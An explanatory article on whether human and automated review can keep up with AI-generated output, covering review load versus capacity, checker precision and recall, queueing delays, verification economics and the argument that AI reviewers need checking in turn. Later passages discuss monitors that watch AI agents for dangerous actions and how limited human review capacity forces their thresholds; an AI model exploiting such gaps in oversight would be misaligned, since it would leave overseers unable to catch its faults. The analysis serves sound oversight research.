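# Can automated checking keep pace with AI-generated output?

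## What it means to check AI output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce program code, scientific papers, mathematical proofs, pictures and music faster than people can review them. Generation means producing such output with an AI system. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether the output meets a stated standard, for example whether a program does its job or a proof is valid. Much of the checking still goes only as fast as people can read, so organisations are handing more of it to AI as well.

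Recent figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate the mismatch in software. The company submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, as a step towards selling shares to the public. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the filing puts the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to September 30 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions in September. The engineers spend more time directing and reviewing that work and less time typing code line by line.

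The figure is hard to interpret. The news site Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Nor does the company disclose how much of the generated code goes into use without human editing. The multiple of 45 is also far above the one Anthropic published a few months earlier in *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the typical engineer got 8 times as much code accepted into the shared codebase per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Part of the difference may come from counting different things. Anthropic added that even the 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

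For a reviewer, however, the problem is quantity, because padded code takes at least as long to read as good code. Suppose that in 2024 a colleague needed half an hour to read what one engineer wrote in a day. If reading time grows in proportion to volume, reading one engineer's daily output takes four hours at 8 times the volume and twenty-two and a half hours at 45 times. Hiring does little to help, because the figure is per engineer, so each new colleague who could read code also produces it at the new rate.

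Software is one of many settings where AI output has to be checked. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50, including job applications, insurance claims, patent filings, music demos and academic papers. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-generated text is overwhelming institutions*, say the common cause is that institutions relied on the difficulty of writing to limit volume, and generative AI has removed that difficulty while the people on the receiving end have not changed.

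### Two questions a checker may answer

Checking an item can mean determining whether AI made it or whether it is correct. The checker can be a person, a program or an AI model. Public debate about AI content often confuses the two questions. An origin detector estimates whether AI made an item, but its estimate does not show whether the item is correct.

*No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) recounts two newspaper pieces from August 2026 that show how easily the question of whether AI wrote a text can displace the question of whether the text is right. Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, used AI to edit an op-ed asking the University of California to bring back the SAT, a standardised admissions test. The student newspaper ran the op-ed through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote, and printed the score of 33 percent. By the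 end of the week, Stankova was defending herself in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, and nobody was discussing her argument about admissions. The case for the SAT would have been exactly as strong with any other score. Conversely, the fact that a program passes all its tests does not show whether a person or a model wrote it.

Some institutions judge a text by how it was produced. The economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times*, which broke the paper's rule against AI in the writing process regardless of the essay's merits. Stankova broke no rule, because the *San Francisco Standard* allows AI assistance. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, give more ordinary examples, such as a school that wants to know whether students did their own assignments, or a shop that wants product reviews from actual customers. A kettle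 review by someone who has never used the kettle is worthless even if every sentence in it happens to be true.

The origin of a statement can also hint at whether it is correct. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that must review whatever the public sends them, Naito (2026) observes that knowing a statement's source lets a reviewer see how it came about, and so whether to treat it as a measurement, an expert's considered view or a guess. This hint becomes less useful as AI's share of the output rises. Where Claude writes over 90% of the contributions, a perfect origin detector would flag nearly all of them, which would not help reviewers judge which are correct. OpenAI trains its automated code reviewer to ignore whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on that system, Trębacz explained that a reviewer that depended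 on the distinction would not scale as agents write more of the code.

### Mechanical and judgement checks

A mechanical check, such as adding up a restaurant bill a second time, uses a fixed procedure, and everyone who follows it correctly gets the same result. A judgement check, such as deciding whether a letter of apology is sincere, requires a person or a model to weigh the content because no fixed procedure can do it, and two careful readers may disagree.

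AI output gets both mechanical checks and checks that take judgement. One mechanical check is a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a formally written proof follows from the ones before. Another is a test suite, which runs software on cases with known right answers. A database lookup, also mechanical, can establish whether a cited article exists. Deciding whether a paper's conclusion follows from its data, or whether a patent application describes something new, takes judgement.

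Most items need both mechanical checks and judgement, because a mechanical check only tests output against a standard that somebody has written down. Looking up a cited article confirms that it exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Software can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test. Even a proof checker can certify a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem from the one the mathematician had in mind, though this leaves only the theorem's statement to judge, rather than the whole proof. The distinction matters for keeping pace because people can buy more computer time for mechanical checks, but judgement takes either a reader's time or that of a model whose verdict is itself an estimate.

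### Measuring a checker

A checker that estimates whether an item is sound will make errors, either by passing a faulty item or by flagging a sound one. For example, if 10 of 100 proposed changes to a program contain a fault and an automated checker flags 17 changes, at least 7 of those it flagged are sound.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
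| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall, the share of faulty items that the checker flags, is 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of sound items that it flags, is 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, is 8 of 17, or about 47%. The flagged share, the share of all items that the checker passes on to a person, is 17%.

In this example, fewer than half of the flags are right even though the false positive rate is only 10%, because sound changes outnumber faulty ones nine to one. Precision therefore can't be found by subtracting the false positive rate from 100%. Precision also falls as the producer gets better. If only 5 of the 100 changes had a fault, the same checker would catch 4 of them and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 30%.

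Whoever runs a checker can usually trade recall against precision. Trębacz described how GPT-5 finds many of the real issues in a code change when told to report every possible one, but mixes them with many doubtful ones. It is right more often when told to report only serious bugs, but it misses more. On the 100 changes, a lenient setting might flag 40, including all 10 faulty ones, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. A strict setting might flag 5, all of them faulty, for a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with the time people spend reviewing false alarms.

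The same measures apply to origin detectors, with "AI-made" replacing "faulty" and "human-made" replacing "sound". Jabarian and Imas also use the false negative rate, the share of AI-generated texts that a detector mistakes for human writing, which is 100% minus recall (20% in the example). A false positive here can mean accusing a person who did nothing wrong, so Jabarian and Imas propose that an organisation first set the highest error rate it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and compare detectors only under that cap. A stringent cap allows a detector to mistake at most one human-written text in 200 for AI output.

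### Who decides, and who answers for mistakes

Organisations usually use both a machine and a person to check AI output. An automated checker goes through everything, flags some of the items, and escalates those to a person, who decides on them.

The procedure in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* is a fairly typical example:

1. A programmer, or an AI agent working for one, proposes a change to the code, which programmers call a pull request.
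2. Several AI agents search the change for bugs in parallel, more of them if the change is large or complex.
3. The agents go over the suspected bugs again to weed out false positives, and rank the rest by severity.
4. The tool posts one overview comment on the change, with further comments beside the lines in question.
5. A person decides whether the change goes in.

Anthropic's training material *AI in the PR review loop* describes a review tool whose findings by themselves neither approve nor block a change. A code owner, the person responsible for that part of the codebase, still has to sign off. By contrast, *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes an automated reviewer at the software firm Assembled that approves low-risk changes on its own.

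If people see only what the checker flags, they read 17 of the 100 changes and can clear the 9 sound ones. They never see the 2 faulty changes that the checker passed, so however carefully they read, the arrangement as a whole can find at most 80% of the faults, which is the checker's recall. If a person must also sign off on the other 83 changes, the 2 faulty ones may still be found, but only if that person actually reads them. A review is nominal when approval continues as a formality after real scrutiny has stopped.

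The review load is the number of outputs per period times the reviewer time each one needs. The review capacity is the reviewer time available in that period at the required depth. When the load ratio (load divided by capacity) rises above one, some outputs go unchecked or are checked less thoroughly than they should be.

When a faulty item slips through, a person or an organisation has to answer for it. Naito assumes that in fields such as patent examination and peer review, accountability rests with the human reviewer or the organisation that deploys the AI, and that neither can avoid it by blaming the system. The *San Francisco Standard* applies much the same principle when it lets AI assist with writing as long as humans stand behind every article. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports that the economist Christian Catalini expects this accountability to give rise to a line of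 business, with profits going to the companies that can understand and underwrite the risks of AI output.

Human reviewers remain answerable for items that a machine has in effect already cleared. Trębacz reported that developers at OpenAI were beginning to rely on automated review to verify code, and warned that its approval is not a perfect guarantee that code is safe to deploy. A developer who merges code because of that approval still has to explain any outage it causes.

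### Three positions and five questions

People who agree on all of the above still disagree about whether checking can keep pace. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect it to fall behind unless firms and governments invest heavily in verification, because automated work keeps getting cheaper while human time and experience limit checking. Trębacz hopes that checking can grow with generation, with AI reviewers multiplying what each human overseer can cover. Naito argues that institutions open to anyone must limit the inflow, because hiring and better tools only delay the point when the load exceeds what reviewers can handle.

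The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **Is checking cheaper than producing?** The generation-verification gap is how much better, or more cheaply, a model checks an answer than it produces one. A wide gap would let a modest budget for checking cover a large output.
2. **Do AI checkers miss what AI producers get wrong?** Errors are correlated when producer and checker, or several checkers, tend to go wrong on the same items. A second model adds little if it is blind in the same places as the first.
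3. **How has automated code review performed?** Software companies have gone furthest in giving review to AI, so the hope that checking can scale has its most direct trial there.
4. **How has detection of AI-made content performed at scale?** An error rate that looks negligible on a few hundred test items can mean thousands of wrong accusations on a large platform.
5. **What happens to human review under overload?** Reviewers with too much to read may turn items away, let a queue build up, or go on approving without reading. The case for limiting the inflow rests largely on how often they do the last of these.

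## The ratio of review load to review capacity

Five reviewers who each have 30 hours a week for reading can supply 150 hours between them. If 200 submissions arrive in a week and each takes 40 minutes to read properly, the team needs about 133 hours and copes. If 300 arrive, it needs 200 hours, and 50 hours of reading do not happen. Naito writes the comparison as an inequality that has to hold if review is to be more than a formality:

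V × L ≤ C

The review load is V × L, where V is the number of outputs per period and L is the reviewer time each one needs. The load ratio is this load divided by the review capacity, C. It is 0.89 in the team's first week and 1.33 in its second.

*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) made an earlier version of the argument, comparing volume alone with human capacity. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) similarly compares the rate at which decisions arrive with the rate at which a person can verify them. Adding L matters because items differ so much. A patent application with three claims and ten pages counts the same in V as one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references.

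When the ratio passes one, reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. The number that get through is

undetected errors = V × p × (1 − d)

where p is the probability that an output contains an error and d is the probability that review detects it. Suppose that 10% of the submissions are faulty and the team catches 80% of the faults while it has time. In the first week it catches 16 and misses 4. If d falls to 60% in the overloaded week, it catches 18 and misses 12. The misses have tripled, but the institution only observes the catches, and those have hardly moved.

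Better AI doesn't necessarily help, because the volume V can rise faster than the error rate p falls. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals go up by half.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it rests on no measurements from any institution. C is especially hard to estimate because it counts only the hours in which reviewers still read properly, which may be fewer than the hours they are paid for. An institution could estimate C by plotting daily workload against missed defects and later reversals, then looking for the point where errors begin to climb. If reviews become shallower gradually as work piles up, the rise in errors may be gradual too, and a ratio of one would not be a sharp threshold.

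Naito also limits the argument to fields where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can settle whether work is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for mistakes, and anyone may submit work. The argument does not cover a hospital that uses AI to help diagnose its own patients, because the hospital's caseload does not grow with the AI's output.

### Why steady hiring loses to compound growth

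Naito assumes that load grows by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, as when an institution hires the same number of reviewers every year. Load is volume times time per item, so if volume rises 20% and each item takes 10% longer, load rises 32% (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32).

In one example, an institution starts with twice the review capacity it needs. Its review load grows by 30% a year, and each year it adds 150 hours of weekly review capacity.

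| Year | Load (hours a week) | Capacity (hours a week) | Load ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 845 | 1,300 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1,428 | 1,600 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1,856 | 1,750 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 6,893 | 2,500 | 2.76 |

Load overtakes capacity after about 4.7 years. A short proof shows that different starting figures would change the date, but load would still overtake capacity eventually. In the proof, g is the yearly growth rate of load.

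1. Each year load multiplies by the same factor, 1 + g.
2. Capacity gains the same number of hours each year, so its percentage growth shrinks as the total gets larger. In the table, 150 hours is a 15% increase in the first year and about 6% in the tenth.
3. At some point that percentage drops below half of g and stays there. From then on the load ratio multiplies each year by at least (1 + g)/(1 + g/2), which is about 1.13 when g is 30%.
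4. A number that grows by at least 13% a year eventually passes any limit, including one, however small it was at the start.

Naito's own proof uses logarithms and also gives the time when load overtakes capacity. If s is initial capacity divided by initial load, and a is the yearly addition to capacity as a fraction of initial capacity, load overtakes capacity at the time t when (1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t). This equation has exactly one positive solution, so load stays above capacity after that.

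The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, but the conclusion depends on whether review load compounds. Naito assumes that volume grows by 10% to 27% a year. That range comes from a study of preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%. Those were one-off increases, which Naito converted to annual rates by assuming that adoption spreads over a few years. Volume has grown faster in some fields. Mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 33.5% higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. There is no direct evidence that review time per item is growing. Growth also can't compound forever in any field, so the proof is best read as a warning about the next several years.

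### How much time each remedy buys

The proof has three corollaries, which distinguish remedies that change the level of load or capacity from those that change a growth rate.

A one-time increase in review capacity adds a fixed delay before load overtakes capacity. If load grows at 30% a year and hiring stops, doubling capacity delays the crossing by 2.6 years, the time load takes to double. Doubling it again adds another 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in load delays the crossing by only 11.4 years. Continued hiring lengthens these delays somewhat. If the institution in the table doubled both its staff and its yearly additions, the crossing would move from 4.7 years to 8.4.

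Slower growth in review load extends the time before load reaches capacity. If capacity stays fixed, cutting the growth rate from g to g′ multiplies that time by ln(1 + g)/ln(1 + g′). Going from 30% to 15% multiplies it by almost 1.9, and going from 30% to 5% multiplies it by 5.4. If load stops growing while it is still below capacity, it will never reach it.

How the two kinds of remedy compare depends on how much slack the institution has left.

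| Load at the start, as a share of capacity | No remedy | Capacity doubled | Growth cut to 15% | Growth cut to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 5.0 years | 14.2 years |
| 10% | 8.8 years | 11.4 years | 16.5 years | 47.2 years |

An institution already using half its review capacity gains slightly more from doubling its staff than from halving the growth rate of its review load. Cutting growth further or earlier helps far more than hiring does, which is why Naito prefers to limit the inflow.

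The third corollary drops the assumption that capacity grows by fixed steps. If capacity also compounds, at a rate h, load overtakes it only if g is larger than h. If capacity starts at twice the load and grows at 25% a year while load grows at 30%, load overtakes it after nearly 18 years. If both grow at 30%, load never overtakes capacity. Whether checking can keep pace therefore depends on whether review capacity can be made to compound. The number of trained people would have to grow as fast as AI output does. The number of AI reviewers plainly can grow that fast, but Naito does not count them as capacity, reasoning that somebody must check them too.

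At least one institution has sustained exponential growth in human reviewing for several years. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) tracks the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of submissions ICLR reviewed rose from 1,565 to 19,474, or about 43% a year. The number of reviews rose from 4,764 to 75,859, and since 2021 each paper has had about four. This growth is partly explained by a 2025 rule that every submission must have an author who registers to review, which ties capacity to volume. A patent office could hardly adopt a similar rule for its applicants. The number of reviews also doesn't show how thorough they are. The average review was 404 words long in 2019, 507 in 2022 and 439 in 2026, while reviewers' stated confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point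 scale.

### When machines do part of the checking

Where a fixed procedure can do some of the work, overload affects only the rest. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a formula for the share of outputs that an institution manages to check. Translated into Naito's symbols, and with m for the share of checking that is mechanical, it is

checked share = m + (1 − m) × C/(V × L)

for as long as load exceeds capacity. When load is within capacity, the checked share is simply one.

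In Gan's example, a fifth of the checking is mechanical, and people have time to do half of the rest. The checked share is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If volume doubles while the staff stays the same, people can do only a quarter of the non-mechanical checking, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. As volume grows further, the share approaches 0.2, the mechanical part. If all the checking is mechanical (m = 1), the share stays at 1 whatever the volume. The formula assumes that there is always enough computing power for mechanical checks, and it does not measure how many of the unchecked outputs are wrong.

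The share of checking that people must still do limits how much automation can speed up review. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares human work alongside AI with Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about computers with many processors. If a fraction of a job has to run step by step, extra processors can never speed up the whole job by more than one divided by that fraction. By the same reasoning, if people must still do a twentieth of the checking, machines can raise total throughput at most twentyfold, even if they do their own part instantly.

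### An automated first line

Most plans for keeping pace shrink the human fraction by having people read only what an automated checker flags. The load on people then depends on the flagged share:

flags = V × (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

The first product is the number of faulty outputs the checker catches, and the second is the number of false alarms it raises. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses the same sum for systems that search a population for a few real targets, where false alarms about innocent people can far outnumber correct ones.

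In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 1% are faulty. Its automated checker flags 90% of the faulty outputs and 2% of the sound ones. People spend five minutes reviewing each flagged item and always judge it correctly.

| | Per day |
|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 10,000 |
| Faulty outputs flagged | 9,000 |
| Faulty outputs missed | 1,000 |
| Sound outputs flagged (2% of 990,000) | 19,800 |
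| All flags | 28,800 |
| Precision (9,000 of 28,800) | 31% |
| Time to read all flags | 2,400 hours |

Without the checker, people would need more than 83,000 hours a day to review the output, or over 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. With it, 300 reviewers are enough. This thirty-five-fold reduction explains why organisations with a large volume of output use this arrangement, even though 1,000 faulty outputs a day never reach a human reviewer.

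Reviewers spend 1,650 of their 2,400 hours, more than two thirds, on false alarms. Real detectors can do worse. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates how detectors of AI-made images would perform on a stream in which 1% of the images were synthetic. Of the images one detector flagged, 57% would be synthetic. For an ensemble, which combines several detectors, the figure would be 13%, because its false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

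In practice, the calculation often starts instead from the hours available for review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which covers monitors that watch AI agents for dangerous actions, argues that review capacity determines how many false alarms an operator can tolerate, and that the operator then sets the monitor's threshold to match. It cites a 2024 set-up in which people could review only 2% of what the agents did. Some monitors raise too many false alarms for the available review capacity, whatever the threshold.

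Suppose the service in the illustration keeps its 2,400 hours while its volume grows. To hold recall at 90%, it has to lower the false positive rate to leave time for the extra true flags.

| Outputs a day | Faulty outputs flagged | Room for false alarms | Highest affordable false positive rate | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 18,000 | 10,800 | 0.55% | 2,000 |
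| 3,000,000 | 27,000 | 1,800 | 0.06% | 3,000 |
| 3,200,000 | 28,800 | 0 | 0% | 3,200 |

At 3.2 times the original volume, reviewing the true flags alone takes all 2,400 hours. Past that point, even a checker with no false alarms would flag more than people can review. At 30% annual growth, the service's output reaches that volume in four and a half years. If it grew as fast as accepted code per engineer did at Anthropic, eightfold in about two years, it would reach that volume in roughly one year.

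Making the checker more precise therefore helps only to a limited extent. The remaining option is to make faults rarer, but false alarms have to fall as well. With no false alarms, halving the error rate would double the ceiling to 6.4 times the original volume. With the false positive rate still at 2%, it would cut the reviewers' hours by only 15%, because the sound outputs would still produce nearly 20,000 false alarms a day.

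Machines can also repair some faults without a person. For example, a coding agent can rewrite a program that fails a test until it passes. If four out of five true flags were resolved this way, people would have 1,800 left to handle each day, and the ceiling would rise to 16 times the original volume. This works best where a mechanical check can confirm the repair, because otherwise the repaired version is another output that needs checking.

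The service could also have people spend less than five minutes on each flag, or accept lower recall. At the original volume, each percentage point of recall lost lets another 100 faulty outputs through every day.

### Why queues lengthen before the ratio reaches one

A service that staffed exactly the 2,400 hours it needs on average would still have an ever-growing queue, because work arrives unevenly. Reviewers who run out of items on a quiet morning can't save the idle time for a burst in the afternoon. Only spare capacity clears a backlog. A reviewer who receives 54 minutes of work per hour has six minutes to spare, so an hour's backlog takes ten hours to clear. If 59.4 minutes of work arrive per hour, the reviewer has only 0.6 minutes to spare, and the same backlog takes 100 hours.

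Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, makes this exact. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to people who review AI output:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average handling time

Here ρ is the load ratio, and c measures how much handling times vary (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The formula holds for items that arrive at random and go to a single reviewer, or to a team that acts as one. Long waits come mainly from the first factor, which equals 1 when the ratio is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99.

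A larger pool copes better, since a free reviewer can take the next item while a colleague is stuck on a hard one. *SARC* (2026), a design for holding AI agents to rules, uses the version of the formula for several reviewers to model the human operators who rule on doubtful actions. The two formulas give these average waits for items that take five minutes on average, with c equal to one:

| Load ratio | One reviewer | Ten reviewers sharing a queue |
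|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 0.8 | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 0.9 | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 0.95 | 1 hour 35 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 0.99 | 8 hours 15 minutes | 48 minutes |

The pool moves the steep part of the curve closer to a ratio of one but doesn't flatten it. *SARC* concludes that whoever sets the flagging rule has to set the staffing at the same time, because a stricter rule that adds a few per cent more flags can multiply the wait. It also requires the system to refuse an action if the wait for an operator is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone.

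When the ratio is one or more, the average wait grows without limit. Suppose the service in the illustration staffed 2,400 hours a day and its volume then rose by 20%. It would fall another 480 hours of reading behind each day. After 30 days the backlog would be 14,400 hours, and a newly flagged item would wait six days to be read.

Variation in handling time also matters, and AI tends to increase it. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a team that does each task by hand, in about an hour, with one that spends half an hour reviewing an AI draft. In 15% of cases the reviewer misses an error that later takes a long time to repair. The AI route takes less time on average, 0.85 hours, but the time varies far more from task to task. When 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, tasks wait about 60 minutes on the AI route and 50 by hand. When 0.9 arrive per hour, the manual team is near capacity, and the AI route cuts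 the wait from five hours to about three. These figures come from parameters Bartolucci and Vivo chose, not from workplace measurements.

In the same model, AI can stop an overloaded team's queue from growing only if reviewing a task and making the expected repairs takes less time than doing it by hand, and if enough tasks go through AI. If the team has 10% more work than it could do by hand, at least 61% of tasks would have to go through AI. With about 18% more, the queue would grow even if every task went through AI.

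Reviewers can always shorten a queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who weighs the cost of delay against the cost of mistakes lets more drafts through unread as the queue grows. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, similarly find that when an automated system escalates risky cases to human experts, the best policy is to raise the threshold for escalation as the backlog grows. They also find that above a certain volume of work, no policy can both maintain the safety standard and keep the queue finite. This limit is lower when the automated system becomes unreliable for a time. An institution near the limit can report short waits and a load ratio below one by lowering L, the time it gives to each item, but more errors then go undetected.

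## The view that checking will be outrun

An institution whose intake keeps compounding can hold its load ratio below one only if human checking gets cheaper about as fast as output grows. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of checking to fall much more slowly than that, and in some fields to rise. For each kind of task, their model compares the cost of having AI do the work with the cost of having a person verify the result.

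### Two costs that move at different speeds

In the model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify the result follows another formula:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is an expert reviewer's wage, S is the reviewer's experience, and t is the feedback latency, the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right. Latency is milliseconds for a coding error that stops a program from compiling, and years for an investment in a start-up. A long wait raises the cost of checking even if the reading takes ten minutes, because whoever approved the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because it often lets a reviewer foresee how the work will turn out.

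The second formula does not include computing power. The whole asymmetry comes from this omission, which is an assumption about human reviewers, not a finding.

AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage. People can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone will pay for the check. These two thresholds divide all work into four zones.

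| Zone | Cheap for AI to do? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A proof that a proof checker can confirm |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A huge codebase that passes its tests but hides a security hole |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Rewiring an old house, which an inspector can test afterwards |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Picking start-ups to fund, where results take a decade |

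The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share is the proportion of the AI's work that people can afford to check. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, and cheaper computing raises the number that AI can do cheaply from 60 to 90, while the number that people can afford to check stays the same. The measurability gap then grows by 30 percentage points.

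| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do cheaply | 60 | 90 |
| People can afford to check | 50 | 50 |
| Safe industrial zone | 35 | 50 |
| Runaway risk zone | 25 | 40 |
| Human artisan zone | 15 | 0 |
| Pure tacit zone | 25 | 10 |
| Measurability gap | 10 | 40 |
| Verifiable share of AI work | 58% | 56% |

The gap of 10 in the first column understates the problem, because tasks that people can check but AI cannot do offset some of the 25 tasks already in the runaway zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap as a rough measure.

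In this example, checking is outrun even though the amount of checked AI work rises from 35 tasks to 50. Unchecked work rises too, and once AI can do everything that people can check, all further growth is unchecked.

### Why human capacity may shrink

So far human checking has merely stood still. Catalini and colleagues give two reasons to expect worse.

They call one of them the missing junior loop. Reviewers acquire their judgement by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at the level

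S = (hands-on work + simulated practice) / rate at which experience fades

If a junior does 1,000 hours of hands-on work a year and experience fades by 10% a year, their stock of experience levels off at 10,000 hours. If AI takes half the work and nothing replaces that practice, the stock eventually falls to 5,000 hours, and at an unchanged wage the cost to verify doubles. The decline is slow, with about 7,500 hours left after seven years, so a firm that stopped training juniors would notice little at first.

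The evidence is suggestive. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work, while employment held steady or grew where AI assists judgement. These figures measure employment and don't show that the juniors who remain will become worse reviewers, or that firms won't train them some other way. Beane's study of robotic surgery bears more directly on skill. It found that automation pushed trainee surgeons into learning essential techniques through unofficial channels.

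The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same worry to law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but it largely assumes that human competence will keep up with the machine's. Even if a law guarantees that someone is able to intervene, that person may no longer know when to do so.

The other reason is the codifier's curse. A senior engineer who rejects an AI-written change and explains why produces a training example for the next model. Refusing to explain hardly helps, because another engineer with similar knowledge will explain for pay. Each expert gains by selling explanations, even though experts as a group would gain by withholding them.

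This argument is weaker than the one about juniors. The engineer's explanation makes the work cheaper to automate, but it can also make checking cheaper, since the next reviewer can use a record of past failures to decide where to look. Catalini and colleagues urge companies to collect such records for that purpose. Whether the curse widens the gap depends on whether the cost of automating or the cost of checking falls faster, and they give no estimate of this.

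Verification costs more with experienced reviewers if their pay rises faster than their experience. If a reviewer with twice the experience charges three times as much, the cost to verify rises by half. Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why experts may end up working only where mistakes are very expensive, as in health care or finance. Taken literally, though, the same reasoning weakens the missing junior loop argument, because it implies that a less experienced profession is cheaper to check with. This conflict doesn't arise in the core model, which takes wages as given.

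### Why unchecked work can still pay

Firms may go beyond the safe zone because they bear only part of the damage their agents cause. Suppose a firm's agents are likely to cause $5 million of damage a year, and $1 million of checking would cut that to $1 million. Checking is worthwhile for society because it prevents $4 million of damage. But if the firm bears only 10% of the damage, it would spend $1 million on checking to save $400,000. Checking would save the firm money only if it bore more than a quarter of the damage.

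The rest of the damage falls on customers, business partners or the public, often long after the firm has booked the revenue. Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty work looks like ordinary output until it fails. They calculate it as the volume of AI work, times the share that goes unchecked, times the share of the unchecked work that departs from what people wanted, so doubling the volume doubles the harm if both shares stay the same.

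Careful checking also has spillovers. It produces tools and knowledge of failures that a firm's rivals can use, so the firm pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Murray reports that code often ships even when no one can realistically audit it all. As a precedent, Catalini cites the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. The crash shows that such failures happen, but not how often generative AI will cause them.

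More accurate AI may weaken the incentive to check. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organisations tend either to overpay for supervision or to lose it without noticing, and some may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Naito cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves.

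### Naito's conditions and the regress

Naito makes a narrower argument, which does not depend on expertise declining and applies only where the four conditions given earlier hold together: serious harm from errors, no mechanical check, somebody accountable, and open submission. Where errors do little harm, an institution can let them through and correct them later. Naito counts errors in peer review as seriously harmful because others act on published papers. In 2020 a paper based on unverifiable data led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine arm of a major trial. Accountability matters because without it an AI system's verdict could be final. Open submission means an institution cannot control how much it receives. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge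 to AI-assisted drafting.

Patent examination, court filings and peer review meet all four conditions, but most commercial software does not. Anthropic, for example, decides how much code its own agents write, and tests partly establish whether the code works. So Naito's argument does not apply to the field with the most dramatic figures for AI output, although the model of Catalini and colleagues does.

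Naito's reason for not counting AI reviewers as capacity is a regress:

1. An AI checker is right only with some probability, so somebody must establish whether its verdicts are correct.
2. If another AI system does that, its verdicts need checking in turn.
3. Because a person is accountable, the chain has to end with a person.
4. That person has limited hours, so the overload returns.

Someone who approves an item on the word of an unverified checker has, in Naito's view, certified something that nobody reviewed.

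The software researcher Martin Monperrus accepts that reviewers are overloaded but rejects the regress argument. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) calls it a dead end to have agents write code while people remain the mandatory reviewers, because this neither gives real assurance nor keeps up with the volume. A shorter essay by Monperrus offers the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". A competent developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, and a language model produces as many in seconds. A careful reader needs a few hours for one research paper, and an AI can draft fifty in that time. Monperrus argues that review worked because author and reviewer were both human and worked at similar speeds. When the author is much faster, reviewers cut corners and end up approving work without reading it.

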